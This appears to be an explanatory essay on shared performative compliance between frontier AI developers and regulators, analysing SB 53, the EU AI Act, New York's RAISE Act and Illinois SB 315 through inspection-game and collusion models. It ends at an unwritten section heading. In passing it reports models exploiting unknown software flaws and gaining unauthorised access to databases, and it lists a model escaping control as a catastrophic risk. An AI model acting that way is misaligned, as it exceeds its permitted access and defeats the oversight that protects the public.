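# Mutually understood performative compliance between AI developers and regulators

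## What performative compliance is and which AI rules are at issue

Performative compliance means meeting the visible requirements of a rule or pledge without the conduct those requirements are meant to indicate. Social scientists have described it in schools, hospitals and workplaces. Since governments began to regulate the most capable AI models, people have asked whether the companies that build them comply in this way. Suppose a mid-sized company releases such a model in California. State law requires it to publish a report with seven items: the company's web address, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. The company publishes all seven, and a state official checks that they are there and does nothing further. The report is complete and accurate, but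 neither the company's engineers nor the official would cite it as a reason to think the model is safe.

The seven items come from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Nothing in the example is dishonest so far, but the filing becomes performative when the company or the state presents it as evidence of safe practice. Companies with higher revenues must also include summaries of their risk assessments. It is harder to judge whether those filings are performative, because a summary may contain useful information or almost none.

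Shared pretence is performative compliance that both the regulated firm and the regulator recognise and neither challenges. Anyone who alleges it has to show that the firm does not do what its filings suggest and that both sides know this. If only the firm knows, it is deceiving the regulator.

### Knowing, and knowing that the other side knows

Mutual knowledge exists when every party knows a fact, though each may be unsure whether the others know it. Common knowledge also requires that every party knows that the others know it, knows that the others know this, and so on without end.

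A restaurant inspection can show the difference. The thermometer on a cold store is stuck at 4 °C. The owner noticed last month, and the inspector noticed on an earlier visit, when the door had been open for an hour and the needle hadn't moved. Both write 4 °C on the form. They have mutual knowledge that the number is worthless, but the owner may think the inspector believes it, and the inspector may think the owner has never looked. Now the inspector taps the dial while the owner watches, the needle doesn't move, and they exchange a glance. From then on, each knows the reading is worthless, each knows that the other knows, and each knows that the other knows that too. If they write 4 °C again, neither can claim to the other that they didn't know.

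For a pretence to be shared, the developer and the regulator must at least have mutual knowledge of it, meaning that each knows the compliance is for show. Both may be more comfortable without common knowledge, in which each also knows that the other knows, and so on, because each can then still claim that it believed the paperwork.

### Where the idea comes from

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* that organisations such as schools and hospitals survive because they are seen as legitimate, even when their formal structure has little to do with how well they teach or cure. A school that has the expected classifications, credentials and departments keeps its funding, more or less regardless of what its pupils learn. But the expected structure often fits the daily work badly, and close inspection would put the misfit on record. So these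 organisations separate their formal policies from their daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep inspection ceremonial, delegate work to professionals, leave their goals vague and neglect data on results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates.

Performative compliance does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan write that avoidance, discretion and overlooking maintain confidence in an organisation's structure, and that outsiders cooperate in all three. They also explain that a firm rarely admits that its structure does not fit its work because cynically acknowledging this undermines its own legitimacy.

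Meyer and Rowan also predict that decoupling will be worst where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Governments and customers can inspect a car and legally discredit it, they wrote, which is harder to do with a high school graduate, although emissions testing later showed that cars can be hard to judge too. An AI model falls somewhere between a car and a graduate. Anyone with access can question it, but a tester cannot easily show that it would never help someone build a weapon. Regulators can also use Meyer and Rowan's caution that the technology does not determine how easily an output can be checked. Organisations and the people around them often redefine products and services, sometimes making the standards clearer and sometimes reducing outsiders' rights to inspect.

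*Awareness Contexts and Social Interaction* (Glaser and Strauss, 1964) is a better guide to what each party knows. The two sociologists studied dying patients in hospitals and classified encounters by what each person knows about the other and about how the other sees them. In a closed context, one party does not know the truth. In a suspicion context, that party has begun to guess it. In an open context, both know and act accordingly. In a pretence context, both know but act as if they did not. For example, a nurse and a patient who both know that the patient is dying may still chat about plans for next summer.

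One of Glaser and Strauss's opening examples is a government official who suspects that a secretary is a foreign spy, feigns ignorance and slips the spy false documents. This pretence is one-sided because the spy still trusts the disguise. A regulator who silently accepts a hollow report might be in the nurse's position or in the official's, keeping quiet while building a case. The two look much the same from outside. Glaser and Strauss also describe how these contexts change. A single remark can turn a pretence into an open context, so people who want the pretence to last have to keep working at it.

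*The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, gives reasons to doubt that auditors can remedy performative compliance, since they may take part in it themselves. Power wrote mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors who could not judge the quality of care or teaching directly examined the organisation's own control systems instead, checking whether a procedure existed and whether someone had followed it. Organisations learned to keep records that suited the audit. The result was a feeling of assurance that might have little to do with the underlying work, and when an audit failed to catch a scandal, people usually demanded more auditing.

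Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, made the distinctive claim that the structures firms invent to comply with a law become the law's standard for compliance. American civil rights law prohibited discrimination at work but was vague about what an employer had to do to comply. From the article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) to the book *Working Law* (2016), Edelman traced how employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Judges then came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. This is symbolic compliance, which Edelman did not consider always empty, since some of those offices changed how firms behaved.

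A similar sequence has occurred with AI. In the opening findings of SB 53, legislators credit the major developers with having "voluntarily established" published safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and the statute then makes such frameworks compulsory. This parallel concerns the rule's origin and leaves open whether the frameworks are hollow. The legislators also acknowledge in the findings that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, so they at least did not claim that voluntary disclosure was working.

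### The rules as of December 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the law defines by a threshold of computing power. The three American state laws set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier framework is a developer's own published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Under the state laws, it can also serve as the transparency report that developers must publish with each new model.

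The state laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

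The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, though its AI Office can exempt a model above that line or include one below it. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to a July 2026 comparison of these laws by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Meta declined to sign and must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

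The American entries below follow METR's comparison and the legislative texts. For the two later states, those texts are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European penalty comes from Article 101 of the AI Act.

| Rule | What a large developer must disclose | To whom | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Dates of effect |
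|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier framework; transparency report with each new model; critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The public (framework and report); Office of Emergency Services, in confidence (incidents and internal-use summaries) | No routine checker of frameworks or reports; the Office reviews incident reports; only the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
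| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Safety framework; model report before release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office; public summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate risk | AI Office; independent external evaluators, with an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
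| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but with a framework "in detail" and incidents within 72 hours; also a statement of ownership and contacts | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The new office reviews incident reports and can write further rules; the Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, but with incidents within 72 hours; also a redacted report of an annual audit | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General | An independent auditor whom the developer hires; the Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
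| Voluntary pledges | Whatever the developer promised, such as test results or a framework | The public, or the government that hosted the pledge | No official body; journalists and researchers | None under the pledge itself | White House commitments, July 2023; Seoul summit commitments, May 2024 |

As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European laws are in operation. Evidence of how developers behave under them is limited to eleven months of SB 53 and four months of European enforcement. The Illinois audit, which METR describes as a check on procedure and not on whether the models are safe, will not begin for another year.

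The Californian and European rules differ in who can read the documents they produce. In California the main documents are public, but the quarterly summaries of internal use are confidential. Under the European Code the fuller documents go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Journalists can therefore read more of what the Californian rules produce, although officials in Brussels see more than officials in Sacramento.

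Both California and New York lowered their penalties before their laws took effect. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The same amendments also removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. New York cut its penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. The European cap rises with turnover and would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Penalties under the state laws can add up across violations, so the actual gap between state and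 European penalties depends on how many violations an attorney general can prove.

The state laws also face a federal challenge. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker still signed his state's act on 6 July 2026, despite strong opposition from the administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

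### Rules that the developer writes

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier framework. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the handling of incidents, but leaves the content to the developer. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty, so promises that used to be voluntary become enforceable once they are in the document. Critics have already alleged breaches of SB 53.

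How much this binds a company depends on how it words its framework. A developer whose framework promises outside testers four weeks with every new model before release, but who gives them two, has broken the law. A developer whose framework promises to involve outside testers "where appropriate" could give them no access, note its reasons, and probably still comply. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk, which gives companies an incentive to be vague, although customers and researchers who compare frameworks may push them to be more precise.

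A developer can also change the rules in its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General could object to a framework that skipped one of the ten topics, but the act sets no level of safety that a framework must reach. New York's wording is somewhat tighter because a developer there must describe in detail how it "handles" each topic, while California's act refers to how it "approaches" them.

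METR describes SB 53 as requiring large developers to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law does not require developers to mitigate these risks at all. The apparent conflict arises because the law requires a developer to describe its approach to mitigation and then follow that description, so its duty to mitigate is only as strong as what it chose to write.

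Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* is harsher, arguing that SB 53 has companies describe what they are doing without proving that it works. The essay contrasts the law with SB 1047, an earlier California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have barred the release of some models. It also argues that disclosure restrains companies' conduct only when combined with enforcement and performance standards. As evidence, it lists cases elsewhere in which disclosure failed, such as financial disclosure before the 2008 crash. These cases show that disclosure can be insufficient, but not what would have happened with less of it.

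### The case for disclosure laws

Defenders of these laws present them as a way to produce information for later regulation, not as proof that models are safe. The slogan "trust but verify" entered the debate with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned and which set out principles for legislation. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

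The fullest statement of the case for California's SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that a legislature that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma in two ways. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it. It also gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The report adds that the risks have become less hypothetical since the law passed, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to databases. It concedes that SB 53 "will not, and should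 not, be the final chapter", and that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

The strongest part of the argument is that the rules create evidence. Before 2026, a developer could abandon a published framework without legal consequence, and officials had no statutory right to a report on internal use. Even a thin report provides a dated statement that someone can later compare with events, and a materially false statement can now lead to a financial penalty.

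SB 53 is weaker on verification. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it does not assign any office to check whether developers follow their frameworks, and it grants no power to inspect models or records. To verify a developer's claim, California officials must rely on general investigative powers, whistleblowers (whom the act protects), or outside researchers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the Illinois audit as the step from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

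The AI policy field is small. By the time the Carnegie report was published, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' filings, and a member of its advisory group had moved to OpenAI. These moves don't refute the report's argument, but they make it likely that people at the developers and the regulator have a similar idea of what the filings are worth.

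An official who collects the reports, says publicly that they prove little so far and uses them to draft the next rule is not pretending. Glaser and Strauss would call this an open context. The official would be pretending if they had the same doubts but cited a complete set of filings as proof that the models were safe.

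## Working out why both sides accept it

An official who privately doubts a developer's filings may still have reasons to cite them as proof of safety. One way to find those reasons is to list what each side gains and loses from its choices, then ask what each would do if it knew the other's list. Economists call this model an inspection game. The developer either does the safety work described in its filings or skimps on it, and the regulator either inspects the work or accepts the filings as they stand.

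### Listing each side's gains and costs

The game needs five quantities, two for the developer and three for the regulator.

| Quantity | Meaning | What it might include for AI |
|---|---|---|
| c | What the developer saves by skimping | Engineers' time, computing power for tests, weeks of delay before a release |
| F | What the developer loses if an inspection finds that it skimped | The fine, legal costs, lost customers |
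| k | What the regulator pays to inspect | Staff, outside experts, negotiations over access to the model |
| g | What the regulator gains from a finding | Credit for doing its job, a warning to other firms |
| b | What it costs the regulator to have to act on a finding | Litigation, political pressure, loss of the firm's cooperation, questions about earlier reports that it accepted |

It is easy to leave out b. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether AI companies have removed people's data from trained models. It defines the regulator's surplus as expected revenue from fines minus the cost of auditing, so finding a violation brings only gains. In practice, an agency that finds a violation has to act on it, and suing a large company can occupy the agency's lawyers for years.

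Some evidence suggests that b matters even to honest officials. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled regulators who are public-spirited but also want to avoid criticism, so they make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden. Leaver then found that American state commissions regulating electricity prices reviewed those prices more often when their members served longer terms, and that households there paid lower bills. Leaver concluded that this pattern fits officials who fear criticism but not officials whom the industry controls. The data are correlations from one industry, but they suggest that b can be large without anyone being corrupt.

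In the payoffs below, the developer gets zero if it does the work, and the regulator gets zero if it does not inspect. We assume for now that an inspection always detects skimping.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skimps | Developer: c − F; regulator: g − b − k | Developer: c; regulator: 0 |
| Developer does the work | Developer: 0; regulator: −k | Developer: 0; regulator: 0 |

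### When enforcement works

Suppose c is 4, F is 10, k is 1, g is 5 and b is 0, in arbitrary units. If the developer always skimped, the regulator would always inspect, because it would gain 5 and give up only 1. But if the developer expected an inspection, it would do the work. The regulator would then have no reason to inspect, and the developer could go back to skimping. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side has to be unpredictable.

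Let x be the probability that the developer skimps. Inspecting then gives the regulator an average payoff of x(g − b) − k, and not inspecting gives it 0. The regulator is willing to mix the two only if these payoffs are equal, so x = k/(g − b). Let y be the probability of an inspection. Skimping gives the developer an average payoff of c − yF and doing the work gives it 0, so the developer is willing to mix only if y = c/F. With these numbers, the developer skimps 20% of the time and the regulator inspects 40% of the time. Over a hundred years, the developer would skimp in about 20 and the regulator would miss about 12 of those. Enforcement is imperfect, but neither side is pretending, because in any given year the regulator does not know whether the developer has skimped.

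The developer's rate of skimping depends only on the regulator's costs and gains. If the legislature doubles the fine to 20, inspections fall from 40% to 20% but skimping stays at 20%. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, used this result to criticise people who treat the chance of being caught as if it were the chance of rain, even though police officers, unlike the weather, adjust to how drivers behave.

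The result is less robust than the algebra suggests. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive the same equilibrium, then replace the two players with two finite populations whose members copy more successful peers. Chance fluctuations eventually push these populations to an extreme, and very high penalties make it more likely that violations die out. When inspectors are very scarce, however, the penalty again makes no difference. If violations start out rare, inspectors find too few to make inspection worthwhile and give up, and violations take over. AI regulation involves only a handful of frontier developers and one regulator per jurisdiction, so only the general lesson carries over. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews laboratory experiments in which people also respond to penalties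 more than the equilibrium predicts, although higher penalties do reduce inspection.

A regulator could also commit itself in advance. If the developer knows that the regulator will inspect in 41% of years whatever happens, skimping brings it 4 − 4.1 = −0.1, so it does the work. But the regulator then pays for inspections that find nothing. With the payoffs above, it loses 0.41 a year on average, so it would be tempted to stop unless it were bound by a statute or a dedicated budget.

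*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) found the same weakness in a model where a government licenses private regulators to oversee AI companies. The companies see how much a regulator has invested in detection before they decide how safe to be. If the government pays regulators only when they catch unsafe conduct, a regulator good enough to deter every company earns nothing and still bears the cost of its expertise, so regulators do not invest. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe conduct they should have detected, which only works if the government can find out what they missed.

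### When acting on a finding costs too much

If b rises to 4.5 and nothing else changes, a regulator that is certain the developer has skimped loses 1 by inspecting, gains 5, and loses 4.5 on the action it is then committed to. It ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had not inspected. If the developer has done the work, the regulator loses 1, so inspecting leaves it worse off whatever the developer does. A developer that understands this skimps every time and keeps the full 4. The formula for x no longer works, because it gives 1/0.5 = 2 and a probability cannot exceed 1. In the only equilibrium now, the developer always skimps and the regulator never inspects, and neither can gain by changing its own conduct alone.

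The regulator can infer what the developer is doing without evidence from inside the company, as long as it believes the developer has worked out the size of b. The two sides then have mutual knowledge, since the developer already knows what it is doing. They may still lack common knowledge, because neither can be sure which figures the other is using. A developer that overestimates the regulator's willingness to fight will do the work unnecessarily, so a timid regulator has an incentive to keep b secret.

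Suppose we add a required report to the game. A complete filing lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1, and the regulator can detect a missing filing without lowering its own payoff and can easily punish the omission. The developer then files every time and has a payoff of 3.9, and the regulator has a complete set of documents to show the legislature. If the regulator presents them as evidence of safe practice, the two sides share a pretence that neither had to propose.

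The change from working enforcement to pretence can be hard to predict. The developer skimps 20% of the time when b is 0, 33% when b is 2, 50% when b is 3 and 67% when b is 3.5. The inspection rate depends only on c and F, so it stays at 40% until b passes 4, then drops to zero. Counting inspections would therefore give no warning of the change. The share of inspections that find a violation is a better warning sign because it rises with the skimping rate.

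Raising the fine does not help a regulator in this position. With b at 4.5, the developer would skimp even if F were 1,000, because nobody would ever impose the fine. Lowering the cost of inspection below 0.5, raising the gain from findings above 5.5, or lowering the cost of acting below 4 would help.

A regulator may also fear being blamed for doing nothing. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) includes such a fear in a model where the government is one of the players. The government is more inclined to do nothing when regulation costs more, and more inclined to act when failing to regulate would do more damage to its reputation. In our example, suppose that undetected skimping has a 6% chance of causing a scandal, in which a regulator that had not inspected would lose 10. Staying away now carries an expected loss of 0.6 when the developer skimps, slightly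 more than the 0.5 that the regulator loses by inspecting. The complete pretence ends because the regulator resumes inspections, but the developer still skimps about 91% of the time, since x is now 1/(0.5 + 0.6).

### When skimping saves more than the fine

For enforcement to work, c must also be smaller than F. Suppose skimping saves the developer 12 and the fine is still 10. The developer gains 2 by skimping even if an inspection is certain. With b at 0, the regulator always inspects, finds a violation and collects the fine, which the developer treats as a price. Deterrence fails here, but there is no shared pretence, because the regulator openly challenges the violation.

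The two conditions are independent of each other, which gives four cases.

| | The regulator gains by acting on a certain violation (g − b > k) | The regulator loses by acting on it (g − b < k) |
|---|---|---|
| The fine exceeds the saving (F > c) | Some skimping and some inspection | Constant skimping, no inspection; a larger fine changes nothing |
| The saving exceeds the fine (c > F) | Constant skimping, constant inspection; the fine works as a price | Constant skimping, no inspection; making it easier to act brings back inspection but not the safety work |

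Someone judging a real regime can rarely put numbers on these quantities, but may be able to answer two questions. Would the developer still skimp on compliance if it knew an inspector was coming? Would the regulator inspect if it were already sure of a violation? The largest developers could well skimp anyway, because the maximum fines under the American state laws are small compared with their revenue. An official who knows the agency's caseload and its relations with the governor's office is well placed to answer the second question.

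Imperfect detection makes both conditions harder to meet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficient control is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32% in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. If the developer in the first example skimps on a single control and is certain to be inspected, the 32% chance of detection lowers its expected fine from 10 to 3.2. That is less than the 4 it saves, so it skimps. Inspection also stops being worthwhile for the regulator once b passes about 1.9, instead of 4.

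### Favours between supervisor and supervised

In the game above, a pretence can arise without any agreement. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied what happens when the supervisor and the supervised do reach an understanding. The model has three levels: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sees more of the agent's work than the principal does and reports on it. For AI, these could be the public, the developer and the regulator.

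A principal who can observe every payment between the supervisor and the agent can get honest reports by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie. This no longer works if they can hide payments. In Tirole's example, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, and the principal cannot check the count. If the principal penalises faults, the engineer and the worker are jointly better off when the engineer reports fewer of them, and they can share what they save. The reports are then useless, and the principal would do as well without an engineer.

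The two sides exchange favours and seldom money, because money leaves evidence. Tirole's examples include a defence contractor hiring civil servants who have dealt with it, taking the blame for officials' mistakes, and keeping quiet about decisions it thinks wrong. Any of these may be innocent, and the contractor can always say it hired the official for their talent. No court would enforce such a bargain, so it usually relies on a long relationship in which each side can withdraw its favours.

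Suppose b is 2 in the inspection game, so that a regulator that is sure the developer is skimping would still gain 2 by inspecting. If the developer can provide goodwill worth 3 to the regulator by giving up 3 of the 4 it saved by skimping, the regulator prefers the goodwill to the finding and the developer keeps 1. Favours can therefore help stop enforcement when the burden of acting is too small to stop it alone. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this kind of bargain, in which the supervisor stops monitoring, from Tirole's, in which the supervisor monitors and then misreports. When the regulator has stopped monitoring, its own files contain no incriminating document.

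Tirole's remedies include moving supervisors between posts, using outsiders who will not deal with the firm again, and replacing discretion with fixed rules. These can be reconciled with Leaver's finding that longer terms went with more active regulation, because an official can have a secure job and still rotate between the companies they oversee. Tirole's evidence is thin, drawn from earlier studies of French offices and American defence procurement and from what the paper calls "casual observation". It shows that such favours are possible and hard to prove, but an investigator would still need evidence of an exchange before alleging one between a particular developer and its regulator.

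### When costless statements still inform

Even if a developer has reasons to make itself look good, its report may contain information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much, in a model where an informed sender makes a statement that costs nothing and that nobody can check, and a receiver then acts on it. They showed that the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the statement can be. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected an error in one of the proofs, but the theorem stands.)

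Suppose that a model's true safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that the regulator wants to rate it accurately, and that the developer wants a rating 0.1 too high. If the regulator believed exact figures, every developer would add 0.1 to the truth, and the regulator would soon stop believing them. The regulator can still believe a coarser report. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) give the numbers for this standard case in *Noisy talk*. The most informative report has two possible messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the regulator responds with a rating in the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. A developer whose model is below 0.3 wants a rating below 0.4, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it prefers to report truthfully.

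This two-word report removes about 63% of the regulator's uncertainty, measured as variance, so a vague filing can still be informative. But it quickly becomes less informative as interests diverge. The dividing line between the two messages is at a half minus twice the bias. At a bias of 0.2 it falls to 0.1, so nearly every developer reports the better category, and at 0.25 or more the statement carries no information. An equilibrium also always exists in which the regulator ignores what the developer writes, so the developer writes anything. Both sides would do better in the most informative equilibrium, but neither can reach it by changing only its own behavior.

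A safety filing under California's SB 53 can contain both verifiable statements and statements a company can make without risking a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models of these two kinds of communication. In the models of verifiable disclosure, a firm can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. A statement that outside testers had the model for four weeks is verifiable, at least by someone with subpoena powers, and a materially false one can bring a penalty. A statement that the company takes a rigorous approach to risk carries no such risk, because nobody could prove it false. An official can sort a report's sentences this way before deciding how much weight to give the report.

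### How the pattern forms

Shared pretence can develop after a regime begins. A regime can start close to the first example, where the regulator can afford inspections and isn't embarrassed to act, and move towards the second as several ordinary developments make inspections more expensive or action more embarrassing.

Performative compliance often begins with a vague standard. Under a law that sets no required level of safety, such as SB 53, an inspector who finds that a developer did little testing still has to argue that it was inadequate. That makes inspections longer and findings weaker, so k rises and g falls.

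The regulator then turns to the firms for help, because they control the evidence and have the engineers who understand the systems. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) notes that under the EU AI Act the provider often keeps control of training data, test protocols, the logs of simulated attacks and the terms of access. It also cites scholars who think the European AI Office has too few resources for the evidence it must handle. A regulator that relies on a company's cooperation to understand next year's models risks losing that cooperation if it sues the company over this year's, so b rises.

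Writing a report is less work than doing what it describes. Once a legal team has a template, each further filing takes little effort. If the regulator accepts these filings, the developer learns that the template is enough.

Rivals can read a published filing and copy it. When every company files much the same document, a regulator that rejects one has to explain why it accepted the others. Competition also raises c, because skimping saves time as well as money. In the model that Bova and colleagues use, companies that take risks usually reach the market first, which puts companies that always take precautions at a disadvantage. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general AI developer and a specialist company that adapts its product, and proves that a weak legal minimum for safety that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than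 having no minimum.

Finally, hollow reports become harder to challenge the longer a regulator has accepted them. An official who objects to a template in its ninth year has to explain why the agency accepted it for the previous eight, whereas the same objection in the first year would have looked diligent. Suppose, for illustration, that b starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 with each year of accepted reports. After eight years it reaches 4, where inspection stops being worthwhile, and after nine it is 4.5, as in the second example. Nothing else has changed, and no one has decided to stop enforcing the law. The burden falls partly on individuals, so a newly appointed agency head may be able to act where a predecessor could not.

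AI laws are so new that this last development has had little time to take effect under them. If a shared pretence already exists there, vague standards and regulators' dependence on the firms are more likely to have caused it than embarrassment about the past. Voluntary pledges are older, so officials have more to explain about them.

The process described here could also reverse at several points. Customers might prefer the company with the more specific report, which would stop the copying. A regulator with its own engineers depends less on the firms. Only evidence can show whether either is happening.

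### A model of firms that stop at the visible minimum

Burnat and Davidson model the firm's side of the arrangement in more detail. In the outcome, which they call proxy compliance, a vendor meets the visible requirement exactly but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. The term is broader than performative compliance because it also includes vendors that do nearly enough.

The two players are an AI vendor and a deployer, a business that builds the vendor's system into its own work. The vendor moves first and chooses how auditable to make the system (t) and how much effort to put into reducing harm, or mitigation (e). The deployer sees both choices, adopts the system if t reaches a minimum set by procurement rules or certification, and decides how closely to monitor it (m). Then harm either occurs or does not. Its probability is a starting risk minus e. Usable evidence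 against the vendor arises with probability

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where α and β measure how strongly auditability and monitoring help to produce evidence. With no auditability and no monitoring, p is zero. It rises with both, but each further increase adds less than the one before.

The vendor sets its openness, t, exactly at the minimum, because less would lose the sale, while more would cost money and make evidence against the vendor more likely without bringing in more customers. It decides separately how much to invest in mitigation, and invests only as much as the expected penalties justify. Those penalties depend partly on the deployer's monitoring, which weakens when switching vendors is expensive, because a deployer that cannot credibly threaten to leave has less use for any evidence it finds.

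Burnat and Davidson work through an example with a starting risk of 0.6, a required auditability of 0.2 and most other quantities set to 1. The best outcome for society would be mitigation of 0.6, which removes the harm entirely. They compare three settings that differ in the cost of switching vendors and the amount of independent auditing.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Auditability (t) | Monitoring (m) | Mitigation (e) | Expected harm |
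|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Auditability is 0.2 in every row. Someone who checked only whether the vendor met the visible requirement would give the same verdict on a product with an expected harm of 0.37 and on one with none. Easier switching reduces harm by about 27%. In the last setting, monitoring falls to zero because no harm remains.

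The last row overstates the importance of the combination. By Burnat and Davidson's calculation, an independent audit of about 0.42 would alone eliminate the harm in this example, whatever the switching cost, so the value of 1 is more than twice what is needed. The audit figure is an index of how exposed the vendor is to penalties, not a probability, and the example's numbers are illustrative rather than drawn from a real market.

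Several assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. Everyone in the model knows how dangerous the system is, whereas developers and regulators disagree about that or do not know. The model has one vendor and one round, so there are no rivals to copy and no reputation to lose. Its deployer monitors because the deployer would bear the harm, but many victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would have no connection with the business that used the AI system.

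The model's most important limit in explaining shared pretence is that its regulator makes no choices. The regulator is represented only by fixed numbers, such as the size of the penalty and the amount of auditing, and the penalty applies whenever usable evidence exists. The model can therefore explain why a vendor would stop at the visible minimum, but not why a regulator would tolerate it. Explaining that would require something like b from the inspection game.

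The two can be roughly combined. Suppose the regulator acts on only one in ten of the cases where it has evidence, because acting is costly. The expected penalty in Burnat and Davidson's example falls to a tenth, and the independent audit needed to eliminate the harm rises from about 0.42 to about 5.8. If the regulator never acts, no amount of auditing is enough. Burnat and Davidson accept that audits can themselves become a formality when auditor and client both benefit from the appearance of rigour, and an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested ways of preventing that. But even a perfectly honest auditor doesn't change the vendor's incentives if the regulator would rather not receive the report. Liability to injured parties is different, because a court can award damages whether or not the regulator wants to act.

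## Telling shared pretence from deception, weak capacity and honest compliance

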